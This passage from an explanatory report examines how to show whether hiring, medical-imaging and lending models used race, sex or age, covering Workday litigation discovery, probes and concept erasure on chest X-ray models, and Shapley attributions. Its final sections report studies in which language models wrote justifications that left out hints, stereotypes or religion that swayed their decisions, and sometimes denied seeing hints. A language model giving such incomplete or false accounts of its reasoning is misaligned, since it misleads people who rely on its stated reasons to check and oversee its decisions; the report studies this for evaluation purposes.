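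Pooling employers' results can also produce an age gap that exists at no single employer. This happens if older people apply mostly for jobs where the tool recommends few applicants of any age. The Berkeley admissions figures showed a similar effect.

An analyst can avoid this by comparing applicants only with others who applied for the same job. Suppose a posting has n applicants, of whom m are over 40, and the tool recommends r of them. If age makes no difference, then

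expected number over 40 = m × r / n

variance = m(n − m) × r(n − r) / [n²(n − 1)]

The analyst adds up the shortfalls over all postings and divides the sum by the square root of the summed variances to express the total shortfall in standard deviations.

If a job posting has 20 applicants, eight of them over 40, and the software recommends five, random selection would recommend two people over 40 on average, with a variance of 0.95. Suppose the software falls short of that average by half a person per posting. Over four postings, the total shortfall is two people, or about one standard deviation, which could easily be chance. Over 100 postings, it is 50 people, or about five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance.

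This calculation addresses the objection about pooling, but not the one about identifying the practice. If the 100 postings all used the same version of Candidate Skills Match, the plaintiffs could name that tool as the practice. If some used HiredScore, the analyst would have to separate those postings or show that the tools work alike. Title VII, the statute on race and sex, lets plaintiffs challenge a whole decision process as one practice when they cannot separate its elements for analysis. This rule helps plaintiffs more against a single model that combines hundreds of inputs than against separate products that an employer can switch on one at a time.

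### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant flow data (who applied for each job and what happened) | Whether there is a gap, and how large | Employers |
| Scores and settings | Whether the AI assessed a person and the employer saw the result | Employers, on Workday's servers |
| Old model versions and training data | How the tool would have scored a given résumé in 2021 | Vendor |
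| Validation studies | Whether people with higher scores do the job better | Vendor, with employers' data on their staff |
| Internal bias tests | What the vendor knew about any gap, and when | Vendor |

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its customers' applicant data. She found that Workday did not legally control the data because it had no right to obtain them on demand, even though its contracts allow disclosure under a court order. Some employers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

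Workday's customers own the records and have reason to want them kept confidential. But the ruling also makes it harder for the plaintiffs to show who belongs in the case. Workday argues for breaking up the collective partly because there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The scores that would show whether it did are largely in data that Workday does not have to hand over.

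The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the selected data, the code and the results, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had never submitted the results to a regulator. She distinguished raw data, which are not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. Judge Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

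According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the plaintiffs argued that Workday gave up the privilege by advertising its tests in a public fact sheet, showing some of the data to an outside auditor, and failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. The magistrate judge rejected the fact sheet argument, holding that a company does not give up the privilege by mentioning outside court that its tests exist. If Workday tells a jury that its tests found no bias, it will probably have to disclose them. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents defendants, advises its readers to keep tests run for legal advice separate from those run to satisfy regulators. This separation lets companies look for problems candidly, but a court may then see only the tests they expected to publish.

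Workday's secrecy has done it little harm so far because the plaintiffs have to prove the disparity first. VU Amsterdam had to rebut a presumption against it, and a confidential study did not help it do so.

The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to federal agencies because the company uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports may show what Workday knew about differences by race and sex, but the standard workforce report does not include age and covers employees rather than applicants. In an earlier dispute, the plaintiffs asked for the demographic groups of the people in Workday's bias evaluation data, and Workday replied that "no such data exists" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025)). Workday may have evaluated bias by estimating race and sex from names, or by swapping names on identical résumés, but the public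 orders do not describe its method.

Vendors may also object that a model is a trade secret. In federal court this objection is usually weaker than a claim of privilege, because a judge can let the other side's lawyers and experts examine the model under a confidentiality order, while privileged material does not have to be disclosed at all.

An employer that uses such a tool can have as much trouble as the applicants getting evidence about it. It has its own applicants' records, but perhaps too few to reveal a gap between groups, and it may have no right to see the model, earlier versions or the vendor's tests. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate access to scoring data and bias tests before they sign a contract. Without that access, an employer may have to defend a score that it cannot reproduce.

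### Cases by stage and outcome

Four other American lawsuits over scoring or screening software have left very different kinds of record:

| Case | What the software does | Kind of record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | Checks rental applicants for criminal records | Judgment after trial, 2023 | Housing discrimination claims failed; plaintiffs appealed |
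| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Scores rental applicants | Settlement, 2024 | About $2.3 million and limits on scoring |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Helps select insurance claims for extra checks | Pleading decision, 2023 | One housing discrimination claim went forward |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Screens job applicants | Complaint, 2025 | Allegations only |

*CoreLogic* is the only one of the four cases in which a judge weighed evidence at trial. A landlord had turned away a disabled man after CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying record, a shoplifting charge. The judge rejected the housing discrimination claims largely because the landlord had chosen the criteria and made the decision. This reasoning resembles Judge Lin's spreadsheet example, and Workday would like to establish the same defence. But CoreLogic's product filtered records by categories the landlord had selected, so the trial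 did not test whether anyone can prove what a learned model used.

SafeRent settled with Black and Hispanic renters who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers. The renters said its score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guarantee the landlord much of the rent. SafeRent agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated the score. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the court made no finding about the score. A company may settle because its tests look bad or because a trial would cost more than the settlement.

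In *Huskey*, Black homeowners relied on a survey in which Black policyholders reported more paperwork and longer delays than white policyholders. The judge had to assume that the homeowners' allegations were true, so the decision to let a claim proceed is not evidence about State Farm's software.

These cases and *Mobley* therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a defendant can prove that a model did not use a protected trait. Also, most of the claims allege disparate impact, where the defendant does not need to prove this. But in *Harper*, Arshon Harper, who says Sirius XM rejected him for about 150 jobs, also alleges intentional race discrimination. If that claim reached trial, the court would have to consider whether race influenced the screening, and Sirius XM would have to defend software that another company, iCIMS, built.

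## Chest X-ray models: encoding race and using it

A program that checks chest X-rays for disease is not given the patient's race, and radiologists have generally believed that the images do not show it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify race from the images. A hospital that deploys such a program therefore cannot claim that the program had no information about a patient's race. It can still argue that the program did not use that information, and researchers have since looked for ways to test that argument by examining the model's internals.

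### Reading race from degraded images

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three large American collections. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from the other two.

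The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at most. The network could also predict race from degraded images. Its AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the images to 160 × 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 × 4. After one filter was applied, the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, yet the network still performed well. In most cases the network did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

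*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the signal to the settings used to take the X-ray, and reports that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. In MRI scans of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found most of the signal outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports less accurate prediction of race from ultrasound videos of the heart, and suggests that the networks relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The heart studies cannot explain the X-ray result, but they suggest that networks may predict race from a mixture of body fat, equipment and illness.

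Earlier research had found that X-ray models miss disease more often in Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues combined this with their own finding that networks can be trained to predict race from X-rays, and concluded that models "appear to make use of this capability". They did not measure any new disparity in diagnosis, and their experiments do not establish that conclusion. A network's success at predicting race shows that the image contains information about race, but a network trained to find disease may ignore that information.

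### A perfect probe on a model that ignores race

The last layer of a network computes a diagnosis score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a trait from that internal state without changing the network. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the trait, which is only one of the four things "using" it can mean.

Suppose a network's internal state has just two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Two models share this internal state but have different last layers:

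| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | Probe: (h₁ − h₂)/2 | Model 1: 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ | Model 2: 0.6h₁ + 0.4h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid on the lungs, group A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Fluid on the lungs, group B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Healthy, group A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The probe identifies the group every time, and its result is the same for both models because it does not depend on the last layer's weights. Model 1 gives both sick patients the same score and both healthy patients the same score, so the group does not affect its output. Model 2 adds 0.2 for group A and subtracts 0.2 for group B. If the hospital investigates scores of 0.9 or more, model 2 misses the sick patient in group B.

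If a network's last internal state has only two numbers, anyone can compare the weights and see the difference. A real network may have a thousand numbers there, and race is correlated with age and disease, so no set of weights represents only race.

### Probing a network that had never seen an X-ray

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how much a successful probe reveals about a disease model. They trained probes for race on four networks and tested them on X-rays from CheXpert, one of the collections that Gichoya and colleagues had used:

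| Network under the probe | AUC for race (range over Asian, Black and White patients) |
|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Network with random weights | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had no medical images in its training data, so it could not have learned to associate race with disease. The probe worked just as well on it because almost any detailed representation of an X-ray preserves some information about race. A study of mammograms, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, similarly found that race could be recovered from breast-density models about equally well whether or not their training data had included racial variation.

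Glocker and colleagues also checked whether differences between the patient groups could explain the reported disparities. On CheXpert, the model wrongly cleared 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the disparity remained after resampling. The model detected it in 72% of Black patients who had it and 78% of White patients who had it.

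To test whether race explained the remaining disparity, the researchers trained another network to predict disease, race and sex together, then compared the directions in its internal state that corresponded to each. Race and sex mostly varied along different directions from disease, as in model 1, but the score for pleural effusion was still statistically associated with being Black. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their method could miss weak links. Resampling also cannot correct wrong labels. If doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, the model would have learned the same mistakes, and the test set would count them as correct.

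### Varying the encoding

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model encodes a trait and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this mainly with age, which is a hard case because age affects the risk of disease. They gave a disease model a second output that predicted age. During training, a multiplier determined whether the network was rewarded or penalised for making age readable from its internal state. They trained five models at each of 25 multiplier settings, which gave them 125 models to compare.

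For each model, the researchers measured how accurately a probe could read age and how much the error rates for pleural effusion changed with age. If the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, age is probably serving as a shortcut. The rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.22 on the original data. It rose to 0.67 when they selected training data in which patients with the condition were about 11 years older on average than those without it. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation.

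The strength of the age encoding alone would not have revealed how much a model's error rates varied with age. Among models whose probes misjudged age by about nine years on average, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

Brown and colleagues then tested race in models that detect an enlarged heart. Unfairness did increase with how strongly the models encoded race (correlation 0.47), and some models that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate. This is much better evidence that the models used race than a successful probe would be. A skin-disease model also encoded age strongly, and its accuracy in recognising acne varied greatly with age, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Something else caused the disparity. Acne may look different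 in older patients, or the training data may have contained too few of them.

The test is difficult to use as a defence. It evaluates a training method rather than the particular model a hospital bought, and only someone with the training data can run it. It also detects a shortcut only if the shortcut changes the chosen measure of fairness. For example, a model could use race in ways that harm some Black patients and help others, leaving the group's error rates unchanged.

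### Corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks and several methods of removing shortcuts. Among models trained on the same data for the same task, those that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the team highlights. Brown and colleagues found that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared models trained on data with different links between age and disease, where the same amount of encoding can do very different amounts of harm.

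The best correction methods closed most of the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy, though some of the fairer models gave less reliable probabilities. The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of task and trait that Yang and colleagues examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained on Stanford's X-rays wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate at Stanford, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

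A developer's test results are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave at a hospital with different patients and equipment. A developer who has to choose a model without data from that hospital can use the amount of encoding as a useful guide. Among models of adequate accuracy, those that encoded the least about the trait had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps in the developer's own tests.

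### Erasing a trait

Concept erasure edits a model's internal state to remove a trait. If the model cannot read race from the edited numbers, it cannot use race in later steps. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely studied method, short for "least-squares concept erasure", that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces each patient's internal state x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average over all patients. W rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the part that varies with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The edit moves every patient to the average along the direction that separates the groups. The edit that reduced bias in hiring models did much the same, but this one makes the smallest change that achieves its guarantee.

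In the example with two numbers, if all four kinds of patient are equally common, the edit sets both numbers to 1 for sick patients and to 0 for healthy ones. Model 1's scores stay the same. Model 2 loses its adjustment of 0.2 and gives the same scores as model 1.

The edit guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the trait from the edited numbers better than a constant guess. This is true if and only if the edited numbers have the same average in every group. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group equals its prediction from the group's average numbers, so groups with the same average numbers get the same average prediction. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, predictions that vary around this shared average can't do better than guessing the average every time.

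The guarantee covers only differences in averages. Suppose that after the edit, half of group A scores 40 and half scores 60, while half of group B scores 10 and half scores 90. Both groups average 50, as the guarantee requires. If the hospital treats everyone who scores 80 or more, it treats half of group B and nobody in group A.

### Nonlinear recovery and later layers

A later layer can also make the trait linearly readable again. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are always equal in group A (both 1 or both −1, equally often) and always opposite in group B. Both average zero in each group, so LEACE changes nothing. But if the next layer computes |h₁ + h₂|, it gets 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. Age and distance combined in the same way in the invented student profile.

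The LEACE paper therefore also proposes erasing the trait at every layer, starting with the first and passing the edited numbers on to the next. It tests this on language models by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For one model, LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from what was erased and not from the editing itself. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which the paper attributes to unintended damage. The harm from erasure can therefore overstate how much a model relied on a trait.

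They suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from reading the trait without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the model's internal state could hold the trait encrypted, so a tester's failure to read it would prove very little.

### Why race can remain readable among the sick

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, identify another problem, which arises whenever the trait is correlated with the diagnosis. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease. Let s be the average of some internal number among sick patients and h its average among healthy patients, and suppose that neither depends on the group. LEACE requires both groups to have the same overall average:

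0.8s + 0.2h = 0.2s + 0.8h

This is true only if s = h, in which case the number no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. If the number does distinguish them, its average must differ between groups A and B among the sick, the healthy or both. He and colleagues prove that, in general, an edit that hides the trait in the whole population must either remove the linear signal for the disease or leave the trait linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

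They confirmed this on chest X-rays, with a chest tube as the trait to hide and a collapsed lung as the diagnosis. After LEACE, a test on all patients together found less information about the tube than the diagnosis alone would have revealed. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear classifiers. Both versions guarantee equal averages only on the data used to fit them, so a hospital would have to check new patients separately.

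The comparison within a diagnosis is often more relevant to a discrimination claim, because the law compares people in similar situations. An experiment with short biographies in *LEACE* suggests how large a gap can remain within groups despite the overall guarantee. After gender was erased, a classifier's accuracy in predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their actual profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited data, the gap rose to 0.158, although no linear classifier could predict gender from it overall.

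### When erasing race changes nothing

A hospital might erase race from its model, find that diagnoses are as accurate as before and conclude that the model never used race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, provide the data to test that reasoning. They used 230,697 X-rays and six image models that had not been trained on that collection. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they removed what a linear model could predict from the internal state, then trained a new diagnostic classifier on what was left:

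| Characteristic removed | AUC of the probe before removal | Average loss of diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these to read and mattered least to the diagnosis. Removing race also barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences in how often the groups have each condition and how it appears on their X-rays. If so, a hospital could show that its model makes no linear use of race and still have to justify the model's unequal accuracy under indirect discrimination law.

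But the small losses do not prove that the models ignored race. After the removal, a small neural network could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a nonlinear classifier could have used both. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to linear use. They also tried nonlinear erasure on five characteristics, and sex and race again mattered least, though their effect was not quite zero.

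Another problem is that retraining shows only that a new classifier can work without using race, not that the old one did. If a bank's model deducted 40 points from every woman, the bank might retrain it without any information about sex and find that the new model predicts default just as well. The women refused by the old model would still have a claim, because the new model's accuracy doesn't change how the old one scored them.

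Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual results change. Model 2 in the example ranks both sick patients above both healthy ones, so its AUC is a perfect 1, and it stays 1 after erasure. Yet before erasure, group membership shifted every patient's score by 0.2, enough to make the hospital miss a sick patient at a threshold of 0.9.

The hospital could avoid the last two problems by leaving the final layer unchanged and comparing each patient's score before and after erasure. This would expose model 2, but it would also raise false alarms wherever disease rates differ by race. LEACE gives every group the same average score, so it would change the scores of even a model that ignored race and diagnosed everybody correctly. If no score changed, the hospital would learn only that the groups' average scores were already equal, as they are when one group's scores are 40 and 60 and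 the other's are 10 and 90.

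## Feature attributions and written reasons as evidence

An expert needs access to a model's internal state to probe it for race or erase race from it. A lender accused of discrimination is more likely to submit a feature attribution, which divides the applicant's score among the inputs, with so many points for income, so many for debt and none for race. If the lender used a language model, it can also submit the reasons the model wrote for its decision. Both resemble the account a loan officer might give in court, but the lender has to show that they describe what the model did.

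### Two charts for one decision

Many attribution charts use Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a cost or a gain among players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Imagine revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time, in random order, and updating the expected score after each. An input's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed:

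φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the expected output once the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate v(S). Suppose a lender's model receives race and a postcode score of 0 or 1, and outputs the postcode score. Two racial groups, A and B, are equally common. In group A 80% of people have a score of 1, and in group B 20% do. For an applicant from group A with a score of 1, the model outputs 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between postcode and race.

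*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the two main conventions for filling in unknown inputs. The interventional convention draws them at random from the whole population, while the conditional convention draws them from people who share the values already revealed.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only race known | 0.5 | 0.8 |
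| Only postcode score known | 1 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to postcode** | **0.5** | **0.35** |
| **Credit to race** | **0** | **0.15** |

Under the conditional convention, revealing race first raises the expected output by 0.3, and revealing it second adds nothing, so race gets the average, 0.15. Revealing postcode adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so postcode gets 0.35.

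Both charts are arithmetically correct. The interventional chart shows how the output responds to a change in one input, ignoring that input's links with the others. The conditional chart shows how much learning the applicant's race changes the expected output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional convention for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional convention for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

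A lender would submit the interventional chart. But if the lender has deleted race from its data, race gets zero automatically, so the chart is no better evidence than the list of inputs. The applicant would prefer the conditional chart, which can credit an input the model ignores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that this can help expose a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that such a chart can lead people to conclude that the model responds to race when it does not. They trained a model of diabetes on ten inputs. It used only three, but the conditional convention also credited the other seven.

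Neither chart settles whether the lender "used" race. The zero doesn't measure how closely the postcode score follows race, and race would get 0.15 even if the lender could fully justify the score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third convention, based on how the inputs affect each other in the real world. In this example, race gets 0.15 if it affects where people live, and 0 if a third factor explains the link between race and postcode. The parties would then have to argue about a causal diagram that the lender's data cannot confirm, as with counterfactual fairness.

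### Zero credit for the reason she was refused

An interventional chart can also show zero for race when the model uses race directly. Suppose another lender requires 600 points, and its model gives these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode score 1 | 610 | 590 |
| Postcode score 0 | 500 | 560 |

An applicant from group B with a postcode score of 1 gets 590 and is refused. Any group A applicant with the same postcode score gets the loan. If the groups and the postcode scores are again equally common, the interventional average is 565, so the chart divides a 25-point difference between postcode and race. Revealing her race first raises the expected score from 565 to 575, because group B does better when averaged over both postcode scores. Revealing it second lowers the expected score from 600 to 590. These two changes cancel out, so the chart shows +25 for postcode and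 0 for race.

These numbers were made up to cancel exactly. A real model would rarely produce an exact zero this way, but even partial cancellation can make a decisive input look minor.

### Bilodeau's theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a chart of feature attributions can guarantee little. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the credits add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. In a linear method, if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's credit depends only on its own contribution. Two popular methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

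The theorem assumes that the input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the comparison group includes people outside that range. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bent lines elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Suppose somebody wants to use the chart to decide whether the model ignores an input near the applicant's value or responds to it. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a model that ignores the input, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising one that responds, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule based only on the attribution,

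specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the chart comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

A model with a single input shows why. An applicant has lived at her address for two years. Half of the comparison group have just moved in and the other half have stayed for ten years. Three models all give her 600 points:

| Model | Just moved in | Two years | Three years | Ten years |
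|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time at address | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Adds 20 points a year, up to four years | 560 | 600 | 620 | 640 |
| Deducts 20 points a year, up to four years | 640 | 600 | 580 | 560 |

In each case the comparison group also averages 600, so a complete method must assign zero to time at address. But one more year at the address would leave her score unchanged, raise it by 20 or lower it by 20, depending on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea for models with more inputs. They keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and adjust it elsewhere until the attribution takes whatever value they choose.

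The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for a particular lender's model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks trained on eight standard data sets, one of them on credit approval. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the applicant's own values, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

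The theorem applies to many possible proxies, such as income or distance from the parents' home. It does not cover a yes-or-no field for race, because such a field has no range of nearby values, but the example of the lender with scores of 590 and 610 shows that a chart can fail for that kind of field too.

Attributions can also be made misleading on purpose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) points out that whoever provides an explanation in a dispute often has an interest in making it misleading.

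### Direct queries and simpler models

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose that the output can never change more than L times as fast as the input. A tester who wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output, somewhere within a distance δ of the applicant's value, can run the model at n random points. The test never raises a false alarm, and in the worst case its chance of detecting the change is

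1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs change together, and the same test needs about 20,000 runs for ten inputs.

If a field has only two possible values, one extra run of the model shows whether changing it would change an applicant's score. Changing the refused applicant's race from B to A, for example, raises the score from 590 to 610. Computing Shapley values usually takes many more runs, so a lender that can produce a chart of them can also run this test. The test is better evidence, and a court could reasonably ask for it.

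The other way to avoid the problem is to use a simpler model. If a model only adds up points for each input, a Shapley value of zero for race does show that race carries no points in the two-group example. But a lender with such a model could show the court its table of points instead.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the score alone does. By this definition, Shapley values are informative for decision trees with few levels, but not for decision trees in general. A developer could make its explanations informative by disclosing that the model is simple, or by guaranteeing that an explanation also holds for similar applicants. Günther and colleagues consider current explanations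 of single decisions "meaningless" without such assurances. An investigator can still use a chart to choose which inputs to test, so the claim is too strong in that setting, but it is a fair warning to a court that has only the chart.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that causally affected the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. It need not report every internal calculation. Completeness matters most in a discrimination case, because true statements about a loan applicant's debt are no defence if her race also influenced the decision.

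Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 how models could fail this requirement. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the explanations often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype.

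Those models are long out of date, but newer ones trained to reason at length also gave incomplete explanations. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers included a suggested answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had affected their answers.

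*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. This is a reasonable objection to using hints as a general measure of faithfulness, since every explanation leaves something out. It is less helpful to a lender trying to prove that a model did not use an applicant's race, because race could be the factor left out.

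Asking a model whether it is biased cannot replace testing it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed significant bias in one of 12 cases when researchers asked it directly, but when it acted out characters with different social backgrounds, the characters' actions differed significantly in 11 of 12. The experiment tested how the model portrays people rather than how it judges applicants, so it provides little evidence about the size of any bias in lending.

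### Biases missing from the stated reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models decided on applications for jobs, loans and university places. Another language model proposed traits that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the trait and one that played it down or removed it. The researchers then checked whether the decisions changed more often in one direction than in the other. They flagged a trait as an unmentioned bias if it had a significant effect but the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

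In hiring, five of the seven models had an unmentioned bias in favour of women, and five had an unmentioned bias in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names. These effects were about three to five percentage points. The method also found traits that an auditor might not have thought to test. Three models approved more loans when applicants seemed proficient in English, and two of those also favoured a formal tone.

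One loan experiment shows why stated reasons can be poor evidence. It added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with different outcomes, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. An American lender could offer either explanation as its reason, and a claimant who saw only her own refusal would have trouble showing that the stated reason was a pretext.

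Religion appeared in the model's written reasons for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed, but the reasons for the other 87.6% did not necessarily hide its influence. The reported significance level implies about 350 changed decisions in 2,500 pairs, with only about 90 more in one direction than in the other. Many of the rest may have changed by chance, since the researchers ran each version once, and in those cases it was correct to leave religion out of the reasons. The experiment is good evidence that religion affected some decisions, but weaker evidence of how often the written reasons hid that effect.

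Mentioning a protected trait doesn't prove that a model relied on it. Grok 4.1 Fast speculated about applicants' demographics much more openly than the other models, sometimes adding that they were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Neither the speculation nor the disclaimer proves whether demographics affected the decision. To test that, a lender or an applicant would have to change the trait and compare the decisions.

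Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed a model to be biased, and in half of the cases told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. Their method found 85% of these hidden biases. A lender that ran the test and found nothing would have some evidence that its model was not biased, but only on the traits that the test happened to cover. Some of the edited applications may also have differed from the originals in more than the intended trait.

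### Reasoning without text

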